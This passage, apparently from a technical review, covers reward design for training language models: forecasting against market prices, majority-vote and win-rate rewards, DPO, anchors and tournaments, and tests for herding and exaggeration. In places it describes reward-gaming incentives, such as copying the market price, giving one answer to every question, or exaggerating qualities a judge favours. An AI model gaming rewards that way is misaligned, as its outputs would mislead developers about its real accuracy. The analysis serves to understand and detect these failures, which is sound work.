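Levy first measured how much noise harms training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small language model for coming close to the right answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, to imitate an event that either happens or doesn't. A third rewarded only the correct format, which gave the model no information about the answers. The model trained on right answers solved about 75% of the problems, compared with about 67.5% for format alone and about 65% for random draws.

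The thesis then reports training three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the 512 most traded Polymarket questions, along with short news summaries. The scores below are negative cross-entropies, a logarithmic measure of agreement with the market price, so higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
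| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | not trained |

After training, the small models agreed with the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the training rewarded agreement with the market, so the table doesn't show that they predicted events better. Size made no clear difference after training, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a market on a broken ceasefire had resolved to "yes". The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

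Levy also tried training on outcomes, and the models ended up predicting 50% for every question. This is weak evidence against outcome rewards in general, because the experiments used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts training on uncertain events. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets that choice. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, however, reports that Turtel and colleagues improved Brier scores by 5–10% by training on outcomes.

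### Mixing prices and outcomes

*Advancing Event Forecasting* recommends training on prices alongside outcomes, because a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass them. It also argues that prices are most useful when there are few similar questions to learn from. In example A, the price is off by 0.10, a squared error of 0.01. The average outcome of N similar, independent questions has an expected squared error of 0.21/N as an estimate of the true chance. If the price has the same error on all of them, it is the better estimate when there are fewer than 21 questions, and the average outcome is better when there are more than 21.

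The simplest mixture gives a weight of w to squared distance from the price and 1 − w to the Brier score. The best report in example A is then

0.70 − 0.10w

| Weight on the price (w) | Best report | Increase in expected Brier score | Noise, relative to outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.0006 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0056 | 25% |
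| 1 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0% |

Equal weights halve the noise and lose only a quarter as much accuracy as copying the price. That may be worthwhile early in training or when data are scarce. A reader who knows the price and the weight can also undo the herding, unless w = 1, in which case the report contains no information beyond the price.

Other mixtures can make exact copying the best policy. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes a rule from Halawi and colleagues that counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. In example A, the accepted range is 0.60 to 0.75 if the event happens and 0.45 to 0.60 if it doesn't. If a developer gave a fixed reward for any forecast in the range, endpoints included, the honest forecast of 0.70 would earn it 70% of the time, while copying the market price of 0.60 would earn it every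 time.

A later market price may be a better label than today's. Suppose the market will absorb the model's evidence within a month, along with other news, and the price will then be 0.50 or 0.90 with equal probability. The later price averages 0.70, so scoring the model by squared distance from it rewards the honest forecast. The later price also has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome, and it allows training on questions that haven't resolved yet. In the paper's simulations, a later price was sometimes a better label than either today's price or the outcome.

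The paper suggests giving the market price less weight when the market has few participants, since such prices are noisier. Where no market exists, the model has to learn from outcomes or from some other estimate.

### Agreement with the model's own most common answer

A model's own answers can also serve as the consensus. Under a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. This method is attractive for mathematics problems without an answer key because it doesn't require the developer to know the correct answer.

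Suppose an answer earns 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, and six of eight sampled answers agree. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives each majority answer an advantage of +0.25 and each of the others −0.75. These numbers are the same whether the six are right or wrong. Training therefore tends to make the most common answer more common until all the samples agree. Every advantage is then zero, and the updates stop.

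Training a model toward its own majority answer can still raise accuracy. For example, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time on seven of ten problems. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%. But the developer could have reached about 70% without training, by sampling many answers to each problem and taking a vote. After training, the model never gives the right answer on the three hard problems, so drawing more samples no longer helps.

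Majority-vote training is poorly suited to forecasting. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and answers "yes" in seven samples out of ten, the training pushes it towards answering "yes" every time, and the share of "yes" answers no longer conveys any uncertainty. Gao and colleagues found with survey questions that GRPO can produce this kind of collapse even when the reward is designed to preserve a split in the answers.

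For numerical forecasts, a developer could reward closeness to the average of the model's own samples. This reduces random scatter but can't correct a bias the samples share. If the samples in example B are spread evenly around 3 when the honest forecast is 5, training moves them towards 3. A model that already leans towards the consensus would then give the same herded forecast more consistently.

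A model can also earn the maximum reward for agreement without solving the problems, by giving the same answer to every question. A rising reward shows only that the samples agree more often, so a developer who uses it needs some questions with known answers.

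## Rewards for winning comparisons with a reference model

Unlike forecasts, most written answers can't be scored against an eventual outcome, so developers ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which of two answers is better, and reward the model when the judge picks its answer. Like the contest rewards described earlier, this reward ignores the margin of victory. The model usually can't see the opponent's answer as it writes, so it can't win by copying that answer with a small improvement. A model identical to the reference policy wins half its comparisons against the reference policy, and training can raise that share only by making the model behave differently. How far and in what direction it moves depends on the judge, the opponent and the closeness penalty.

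### The win-rate objective

The win rate is the chance that the judge prefers the model's answer to the opponent's, averaged over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if a developer has only preference data, this is essentially the only measure consistent with both the judge's preferences and how often the model gives each answer. The only possible variation is to apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

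The choice of opponent is harmless if the judge's preferences follow a single underlying quality score. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Under this model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so A must beat C with odds of 3.5, or about 78% of the time. The answer with the highest score has the best chance against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that, without a closeness penalty, the best policy is the same whichever opponent the developer uses.

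The Bradley-Terry model fits some preference data better than others. Zhang and Ranganath relabelled the preferences in two conversation datasets with a judge model, then trained two kinds of predictor on them. One gave each answer its own score, as Bradley-Terry requires, and the other read both answers together. The single-score predictor was right more often on OpenAssistant, where people had ranked whole sets of answers (82.8% against 80.5%). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the predictor that read both answers did better (85.2% against 81.4%), which suggests that one score per answer doesn't fully capture those preferences.

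### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in a detailed, brief or friendly way. The judge prefers detailed to brief 70% of the time, brief to friendly 70% of the time, and friendly to detailed 70% of the time. No set of scores can produce this pattern, because each answer would need a higher score than the next one around the circle. The best answer therefore depends on which answer it is compared with.

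| Opponent | Detailed wins | Brief wins | Friendly wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (50% detailed, 30% brief, 20% friendly) | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| Always friendly | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| A third of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training against the reference policy makes the model friendly every time, because friendly answers beat the detailed ones that the reference policy gives most often. This strategy works against the reference policy but isn't better in general, since a model that is always brief would beat it 70% of the time. If the developer keeps retraining the model against its latest version, the best strategy changes to brief, then detailed, then friendly again.

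Judge models do produce such circles. *RRC* treats them as noise and repairs them by asking the judge to compare each pair several times, then choosing the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Suppose that out of eight votes on each pair, detailed beats brief 7–1, brief beats friendly 6–2 and friendly beats detailed 5–3. The ranking detailed, brief, friendly agrees with 16 of the 24 votes, more than any other, so the repair puts detailed above friendly despite the 5–3 vote. This is sensible if the judge is merely inconsistent, but if people's preferences really do run in a circle, the repair hides the circle by imposing a ranking.

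### Training the opponent too

Munos and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2023, called Nash learning from human feedback. The opponent is also a model in training, and it tries to maximise its own win rate. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium between the two. In the example, both models then give each answer a third of the time, and no opponent can beat either of them more than half the time. Training against the fixed reference policy instead leaves only one of the three answers in use.

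This protection lowers the win rate against the original reference policy. The equilibrium mixture wins 50% of those comparisons, while the always-friendly model wins 54%. A developer whose model will face one known rival, as on some leaderboards, would do better to train against that rival. Zhang and Ranganath also question whether each side's gain should be the other's loss. If each side instead maximises the average logarithm of its preference probability, their rewards no longer add up to a constant, and the equilibrium may be different.

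### Adding the closeness penalty

Most training of this kind also includes the closeness penalty from the first section, with β in place of λ for its size.

The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty has a simple formula:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that, for any policy, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the one in the formula. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are the same, so the formula gives the policy that maximizes the objective.

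The formula multiplies reference probabilities, so an answer the reference policy would never give keeps a probability of zero. Copying the reference exactly is best only if all answers earn the same reward, but the best policy stays very close to the reference if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

With the penalty, the choice of opponent matters even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 2. Against an opponent with a score of 0, they win 73% and 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by about 4.5, compared with the reference policy. Against a much weaker opponent, with a score of −5, both answers win more than 99.7% of the time, so the factor is only 1.02, even though the gap between their scores is the same.

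### How far a win-rate reward can pull

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses a reward for which the whole solution can be written down. An answer's reward is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher, so an answer better than 80% of them gets 0.80. This quantile reward is the answer's win rate against one random draw from the reference policy, if the judge always picks the higher score and ties are negligible.

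The reference policy's own quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. That makes Z easy to calculate:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

The table follows from this formula. KL divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| β | Best answers become likelier by a factor of | Win rate against the reference | KL divergence | Share of answers from the reference's top 10% |
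|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 58% | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 1.3 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 3.6 | over 99.9% |

For small β, the largest factor by which training can make an answer more common is almost exactly 1/β. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million tries can become no more common than once in 100,000, even if it is far better than every other answer. The worst answers change much more, becoming about 2,200 times rarer.

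Sampling several answers and keeping the best has a similar effect. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this method changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its rank among the reference policy's answers. With ten samples, the top answers again become ten times as likely, and the win rate is 91%. With two samples, the win rate is 67%. According to a formula of Zhang and Ranganath's, that is also the most a developer can expect from training a model to imitate the winners of pairs drawn from the reference policy.

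A limited incentive can still lead to exaggeration of qualities the judge scores highly. Schweisthal and colleagues tested three models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using a separate model to score the answers. As they drew more samples, the score of the selected answer kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. A win rate based on that score would have risen throughout.

#### Rewards without a ceiling

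If the developer uses the raw score as the reward, how far training moves the policy from the reference depends on how widely the scores range. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a policy whose average answer scores 10 standard deviations above the reference average, with a KL divergence of 50 nats. The reference policy would write an answer that good less than once in 10²³ tries. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z in this case would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

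No training run reaches that point, because the model can't learn from answers it never samples. But the score keeps rewarding further movement long after a win-rate reward would have levelled off. Zhang and Ranganath show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a Bradley-Terry score as the reward, is equivalent to maximising the average log odds of winning. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 0.40 to a win rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09. The same two steps add 2.2 and 2.4 to the log odds, so improving an answer that already wins easily is rewarded about as much as improving one that wins half the time.

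The scale of a raw score also matters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, but it doesn't change quantile rewards.

#### What training achieves in practice

The solutions above describe where training should end if it succeeds completely. Zhang and Ranganath compared 72 combinations of dataset, preference predictor, reward function and β on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some trained models were worse than the starting model. Lowering β didn't reliably raise the win rate, and neither did replacing the learned preference predictor with the judge used in the final evaluation. How well a run minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate better than any of these choices did. For runs that stop well before the loss is minimised, the formula predicts the direction of training better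 than its result.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the closeness formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when you subtract one reward from another. The method, DPO, therefore needs no separate reward model. DPO scores each answer as β times the log of the ratio, puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the model to predict which answer in each pair people preferred. The pairs usually come from a dataset collected beforehand, so the model doesn't have to write any answers during training.

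The score measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, not how likely it is now. The next table shows two possible results of training on a single pair.

| | Reference policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Rejected answer | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| All other answers | 78% | 86% | 96.5% |

Model 1 has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, so the ratios are 2 and 0.5. In model 2 they are 0.5 and 0.125. The preferred answer's ratio is four times the rejected answer's in both models, so DPO gives them the same loss on this pair. Yet model 1 still gives the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. Model 2 has made both answers rarer, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared, which might be better or much worse. Matrenok and colleagues note that methods based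 on pairs often lower the probability of both answers, which can make long training runs unstable.

For the same reason, a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a rising win rate. Zhang and Ranganath recommend measuring the win rate directly to decide when to stop training.

DPO never rewards copying the reference policy. A model identical to the reference has a ratio of 1 for every answer and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, so it can always reduce its loss where people agree on a preference. How far it should move depends on how strongly they agree. With β = 0.1, if 70% of people prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when that answer's ratio is nearly 4,800 times the other's. If everyone prefers it, or if the dataset holds only one vote on the pair, the loss keeps falling however far apart the two ratios get. The β in DPO sets no ceiling like the factor of 10 under the quantile reward,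 so a developer has to limit the gap by stopping training early.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the pairs by training each answer's ratio towards the exact value that the quantile reward implies. On a set of programming problems, this raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The 2.5-point gap between the two methods isn't decisive, given margins of error of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

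### When most answers beat the anchor

Most methods that developers proposed in 2026 use group-relative training, with a judge model comparing answers during the run. The simplest version compares each sampled answer with one fixed answer, often called an anchor, and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This works well while the model wins about half the time, but stops working as the model improves.

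If all eight answers in a group beat the anchor, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes learning stalling in the same way on problems with checkable answers that a model nearly always solves.

If a model beats the reference model half the time, all eight answers in a group win or all eight lose in fewer than 1% of groups. That share rises to 43% at a 90% win rate and 92% at 99%. At these high win rates, the model mostly learns what to avoid from the remaining groups. When seven answers win and one loses, standard GRPO gives the loser an advantage of −2.65 and each winner +0.38, whether it won narrowly or easily.

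*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance is lost when rewards saturate. Its method restores a learning signal to prompts with saturated rewards and uses standard GRPO for the rest. Average performance rose by 1.8 to 3.1 points, and the gain was still 1.8 points when only 40% of the training data was saturated.

*RRC* uses the number of anchors an answer beats as its reward, which amounts to estimating the quantile reward from a small sample. More anchors give a finer scale, but eight or 16 were enough for most of the gain, and results levelled off or fell slightly at 256. Extra anchors from the same reference policy also help little once the model's answers are better than nearly all of them.

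#### Comparing the model's answers with each other

The alternative is to have the answers in a group compete with one another, so that the opposition improves with the model. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks them with 14. The model first writes one answer without random sampling, and a judge compares the other seven with it. The results set the seeds for a knockout tournament, in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, and an answer's reward depends on how far it gets. The judge is given each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first.

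They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan travel, with groups of eight, and measured its win rate against plans from stronger models.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

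Zhang and colleagues attribute the anchor's weaker result to how it ranks answers: it shows how each answer compares with the anchor but blurs the differences between the other answers. The evidence for this is weaker than the overall averages suggest, because the knockout's lead comes from one of the five task types, searching for nearby places, where it won 69.9% against the anchor's 41.3%. On the other four, the anchor's average was slightly higher (24.4% against 23.2%). The anchor was also the current model's own answer, so it improved during training. The experiment compares using one opponent with using several, and doesn't test what happens when a model becomes better than a fixed opponent.

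Group size mattered more than the type of tournament. Doubling the group size to 16 raised the knockout's win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. Standard GRPO, in which the judge scores each answer separately, stayed at 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that such scores bunch together as a model improves, until the differences within a group are about the size of the judge's random errors.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use repeated tournaments instead. They shuffle eight answers into groups of two or four, have a judge pick the winners, and repeat the process with those winners until one or two remain. An answer earns a point for each round it survives, and its reward depends on its total over several tournaments. On a benchmark of long research reports, their best version scored 55.1 after two passes through the training data. Comparing all pairs scored 50.6, and the best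 method that graded answers separately scored 50.7.

That comparison overstates the tournaments' advantage, because 55.1 is the best result from ten versions, each trained once. The ten results ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 and averaged 51.8, about a point above the all-pairs method. That method uses every possible comparison, so there is no obvious reason for a tournament to beat it by much.

#### Fixed and updated anchors

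*RankBuffer* (2026) tests anchors more directly. For each prompt, it keeps a list of earlier answers, the anchors, ranked by quality. The list starts with four. The judge places each new answer on the list, then ranks new answers against each other if they fall between the same two anchors or beyond the same end. New answers extend the list or fill gaps in it, and anchors that no longer separate any answers are removed. The next table gives the average score on four writing and chat benchmarks for the same eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.0 before training.

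| Source of the reward | Average score | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 201 |
| Separate scores, standard GRPO | 53.1 | 25 |
| Ordered list, frozen after the first pass | 55.0 | 68 |
| Repeated tournaments | 56.8 | 157 |
| Ordered list, updated throughout | 57.3 | 89 |
| Seeded knockout | 57.5 | 155 |
| All pairs | 57.7 | 201 |

Fixed anchors performed worst, behind even separate scores, although they used as many judge tokens as comparing all pairs. The model clearly improved beyond its original anchors. Answers from training made up 71% of the top tenth of the lists by the end of the first pass and 82% by the end of the fourth.

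The evidence that anchors have to keep changing is less clear. When the list began with answers from a public dataset, updating it throughout raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3. When it began with the model's own early answers, updating it lowered the average from 56.5 to 55.3. Ranking the new answers that landed in the same gap helped more consistently. Without that step, all four benchmark scores fell, and the average dropped from 57.3 to 54.3. This supports the explanation that anchors fail mainly by leaving too many answers tied.

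*RRC* reports the opposite result for fixed anchors. With the larger of its two judge models and eight votes per comparison, training against answers from the reference policy scored 41.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.0% for all pairs, and it also did better on two other chat benchmarks. *RRC* argues that fixed anchors keep the standard constant. Anchors from the current model get stronger as it does, so the same answer gets a lower reward than before. This objection matters less under group-relative training, which subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels any loss that all the answers share.

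The two results may be compatible. In *RRC*, training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 27.4% to 41.3%, while in *RankBuffer* the best methods raised it from 31% to more than 80%. The evaluations used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model that improves less is less likely to become much better than its anchors. The anchors also differed, since *RankBuffer* used answers from a dataset instead of the reference policy's own.

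Saturation limits how much a model can exaggerate whatever the judge prefers, a benefit these benchmarks don't measure. Once a model beats its anchor every time, it gets no extra reward for going further. Ranking answers within a group sets no such limit. In a group of eight with evenly spaced rewards, standard GRPO gives the top answer an advantage of about +1.5, whether it is far better than the others or the judge preferred it by chance. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, the longest of eight good answers keeps benefiting from that preference for as long as training continues.

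The training reward won't reveal the problem, because the average win rate within a group is always 50%. Yang and colleagues similarly note that their tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged, because the competitors keep changing, so they track progress with a separate benchmark. That benchmark can also detect exaggeration only if it uses a judge or a measure of quality that doesn't share the training judge's preferences.

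## How to test for herding and exaggeration, and what the tests found in human analysts

For decades, economists have tested stock analysts and economic forecasters for herding and exaggeration, and a developer can run the same tests on a model's forecasts.

### Why closeness to the consensus proves little

Honest forecasters who share information also agree, so a tight cluster of forecasts isn't evidence of herding. In example B, where the consensus is 0, ten forecasters who see the same signal of 10 should all report 5.

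Forecasts that vary less than outcomes aren't evidence of herding either, because honest forecasts also vary less (see the first section). Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the variance of outcomes equals the variance of honest forecasts plus the variance of their errors. In example B, the outcomes have a variance of 100, and the forecasts and their errors each have a variance of 50. If the signal's errors had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the forecasts would have a variance of 10 and their errors a variance of 90. The forecasts would then hardly differ from one another but miss by a wide margin. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005) took this combination as a strong sign of herding, but Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters with poor information produce it too.

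Honest forecasts also tend to be too low when the outcome is high and too high when it is low. In example B, the correlation between an honest forecast's error and the outcome is −0.71. So a useful test has to compare the error with the forecast rather than with the outcome.

### Correlating the forecast with its error

An honest forecast is the average outcome across all the occasions on which the forecaster saw the same signal, so its errors on those occasions average zero. Since this is true for every signal, an honest forecaster's errors average zero whether the forecast is high or low, and the correlation between forecast and error is zero. Exaggeration makes the correlation positive, because high forecasts are too high and low forecasts too low, while herding makes it negative.

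The test has three steps:

1. For each question, record the forecast, the consensus just before it, and the outcome.
2. Subtract the outcome from the forecast to get the error.
3. Correlate the error with the forecast's distance above or below the consensus.

Some researchers define the error as outcome minus forecast, which reverses the signs.

Suppose a forecaster answers eight questions, and the consensus on each is 0. On four of them the honest forecast is 5, and the outcomes are −3, 4, 6 and 13. The other four have the same numbers with every sign reversed. The table compares three ways of reporting.

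| Report when the honest forecast is 5 | Errors on the first four questions | Average error | Correlation over all eight | Outcomes overshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (herding) | 6, −1, −3, −10 | −2 | −0.33 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 (honest) | 8, 1, −1, −8 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 (exaggeration) | 11, 4, 2, −5 | +3 | +0.47 | 3 of 4 |

A regression on the same data measures the size of the bias. It fits a straight line to predict the outcome's distance from the consensus using the forecast's distance. The slope is 1 for the honest reports, 1.67 for the herded ones and 0.625 for the exaggerated ones. Multiplying a report by its slope gives the honest forecast, since 3 × 1.67 and 8 × 0.625 both equal 5.

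Copying needs a separate check. If every forecast equals the consensus, there is no variation to correlate with anything. Near-copies can also slip through if the tester looks at the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the two spreads. A formula in Marinovic and colleagues' chapter amounts to

covariance = w × (w − honest weight) × variance of the signal

where w is the weight the forecaster puts on the signal. In example B, lowering w from 0.3 to 0.05 makes the herding much worse, yet the covariance shrinks from −12 to −4.5. The correlation correctly strengthens, from −0.37 to −0.67.

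### The S statistic

The second test, from Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, ignores the size of errors and counts only their direction. An honest forecast should be equally likely to land above or below the outcome, whichever side of the consensus it is on. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the test as follows:

1. Compute the consensus on the day before each forecast, using the latest forecast from each of the other analysts and ignoring any more than 90 days old.
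2. Among forecasts above the consensus, find the share that also exceed the outcome.
3. Among forecasts below the consensus, find the share that also fall short of the outcome.
4. Average the two shares to get S, leaving out forecasts that exactly match the outcome.

S is one half for honest forecasts, lower for herding and higher for exaggeration. In the table above, it is 0.25 for herding, 0.50 for honest forecasts and 0.75 for exaggeration. With the bell curves of example B, the corresponding values are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.67.

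#### Shared shocks and optimism

Averaging the two shares keeps errors common to all analysts from distorting S. In the German data for 1998, 83% of all forecasts were too high. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86.0% exceeded actual earnings, while only 18.5% of those below the consensus fell short of them. Taken alone, the first share would look like extreme exaggeration and the second like extreme herding, but their average is 0.523. Averaging also cancels general optimism among analysts.

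This protection also makes S less sensitive to bias. If a shock is so large that every forecast is too high, the two shares are 100% and 0%, and S is one half however much the analysts herd or exaggerate. Shared shocks therefore pull S towards one half, and the true bias in 1998 was probably larger than one would infer from 0.523.

A constant bias doesn't distort the correlation test, because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change a correlation. A shock that affects many forecasts at once is a bigger problem. One recession can make a year's worth of forecasts wrong in the same direction, so a thousand forecasts made in a few years may provide little more evidence than a few independent ones.

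#### Why S fails on yes-or-no questions

S shouldn't be used on probabilities. In example A, where the price is 0.60 and the honest belief is 0.70, a report of 0.70 exceeds the outcome only when the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Over many such questions and their mirror images, S would be 0.30, and honest forecasts would look like herding. If the price were 0.20 and the honest belief 0.30, S would be 0.70, and honest forecasts would look like exaggeration. Reporting 0.80 instead of 0.70 in example A wouldn't change S.

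The regression still works. The honest report of 0.70 and the average outcome are both 0.10 above the price, so the slope is 1. A report of 0.65 gives a slope of 2, and a report of 0.80 gives a slope of 0.5.

### Noise, timing and other traps

Random noise looks like exaggeration in both tests. Suppose a forecaster in example B reports honestly except for random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Positive noise raises the forecast and makes it more likely to be too high, so the correlation between forecast and error rises from 0 to 0.33. The test correctly shows that a reader should discount these forecasts, but it can't show whether the forecaster overweights real evidence or adds noise.

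The same noise looks like herding in a test of whether forecasters who are above the consensus later lower their forecasts. A forecast that was too high by chance will usually come down at the next revision, even if the forecaster never looks at anyone else's.

In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt ran both kinds of test on the same currency forecasts. Nearly nine in ten of the revision tests indicated herding when they used the current consensus, but fewer than half did when they used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen. The tests that compared errors with the distance from the consensus mostly indicated exaggeration or no bias.

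The date of the consensus matters in the error tests as well. Suppose the recorded consensus is 0, but news has since raised the current one to 10. A forecaster who honestly expects 8 but reports 9 is herding toward the current consensus. If the test uses the old consensus, this looks like exaggeration, because 9 is farther from 0 than 8 is.

Using a consensus from after the forecast is worse, because it can make an honest forecaster fail. Suppose news later moves the price in example A to 0.50 or 0.90, with equal probability, and the later price is accurate. The honest report of 0.70 is then too high whenever it is above the later price and too low whenever it is below. It looks exaggerated only because the tester used information that the forecaster didn't have.

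Naujoks and colleagues discuss two further problems. S can mislead if companies adjust their reported earnings in response to forecasts, because the outcome then depends on the forecast. Forecasters who repeat the last reported figure with small adjustments can also look like herders. The German forecasts as a whole passed a check for this second problem.

### What the tests found

Comparing the spread of forecasts with the spread of outcomes can be misleading, as the *Business Week* survey of economists shows. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 of the survey's forecasts of annual US economic growth from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between forecast and error was +0.41, which indicates exaggeration. Many readers would instead infer herding, because the forecasts had a smaller standard deviation than the outcomes (1.6 percentage points against 2.2). Forecasters put an estimated weight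 of 0.27 on their private information, twice the honest weight of 0.13. A pure winner-take-all contest would have led to a weight of about 0.32.

The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 separate outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than 1,318 independent forecasts would be. Marinovic and colleagues also caution that overconfidence could produce the same result, and that differences in forecasters' starting beliefs could inflate the estimate.

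The evidence of exaggeration in company earnings forecasts comes from much larger samples. Bernhardt and colleagues examined US analysts' quarterly forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found that the forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of the analysts' private information. Zitzewitz estimated in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers* (2001) that US analysts exaggerate their differences with the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. In example B, an analyst who exaggerated by that factor would report 12 instead of 5.

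For German analysts, Naujoks and colleagues calculated an S of 0.583 (95% interval 0.579 to 0.586) from 77,279 annual earnings forecasts for 1994 to 2005. S was above 0.5 in every year. Honest analysts would score 0.5, and a score of 0.583 could come from every analyst exaggerating a little, so the paper is wrong to describe this result as analysts exaggerating 58.3% of the time. In example B, an S of 0.583 corresponds to reporting about 6.3 instead of 5.

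An S this close to one half is compatible with an exaggeration factor as large as Zitzewitz's if private evidence is weak. Suppose the signal's errors in example B have a standard deviation of 50, so an honest forecaster gives the signal a weight of only 0.04. Multiplying that weight by 2.4 gives an S of about 0.59, because even the exaggerated forecasts stay close to the consensus relative to the spread of outcomes.

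German analysts exaggerated even when forecasting companies on the Neuer Markt, the country's stock exchange for young growth companies, during the technology bubble. Critics had accused analysts of following the crowd at the time. S was higher for companies covered by more than 45 analysts (0.610) than for those covered by 20 or fewer (0.564). That fits the theory that competition encourages exaggeration, but Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the United States.

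#### Currency forecasters

Allayioti and Garratt's data run to December 2024 and cover nine currencies, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most of them. S was above one half for about 77% of forecasters. They also regressed each forecaster's errors on the distance from the consensus. Averaged over currencies and horizons, about half of these regressions showed significant exaggeration, about 2% showed herding, and the rest showed neither. (Their summary gives 31% for exaggeration and 18% for herding, which doesn't match their currency-by-currency results.)

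Noise may account for much of this. At a one-month horizon, almost every forecaster had larger errors than they would have had by always predicting no change in the exchange rate. Forecasts with so little information will fail the error tests whether or not the forecaster is trying to stand out. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the disagreement to differing views, noise and individual error.

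#### Publicity as an explanation

If forecasters exaggerate for publicity, they should exaggerate less in anonymous surveys. Marinovic and colleagues compared the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters with a survey that publishes names, and found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. This is evidence against the publicity explanation, but it isn't decisive, because forecasters reportedly often submit the same numbers to both kinds of survey.

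### Which forecasters are bold

The strongest evidence of pressure to herd comes from analysts' careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus and revised their forecasts more often.

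The dismissals show that inexperienced analysts had a reason to herd. Their closeness to the consensus is weaker evidence that they herded, since an honest analyst with poor information would also stay close to it.

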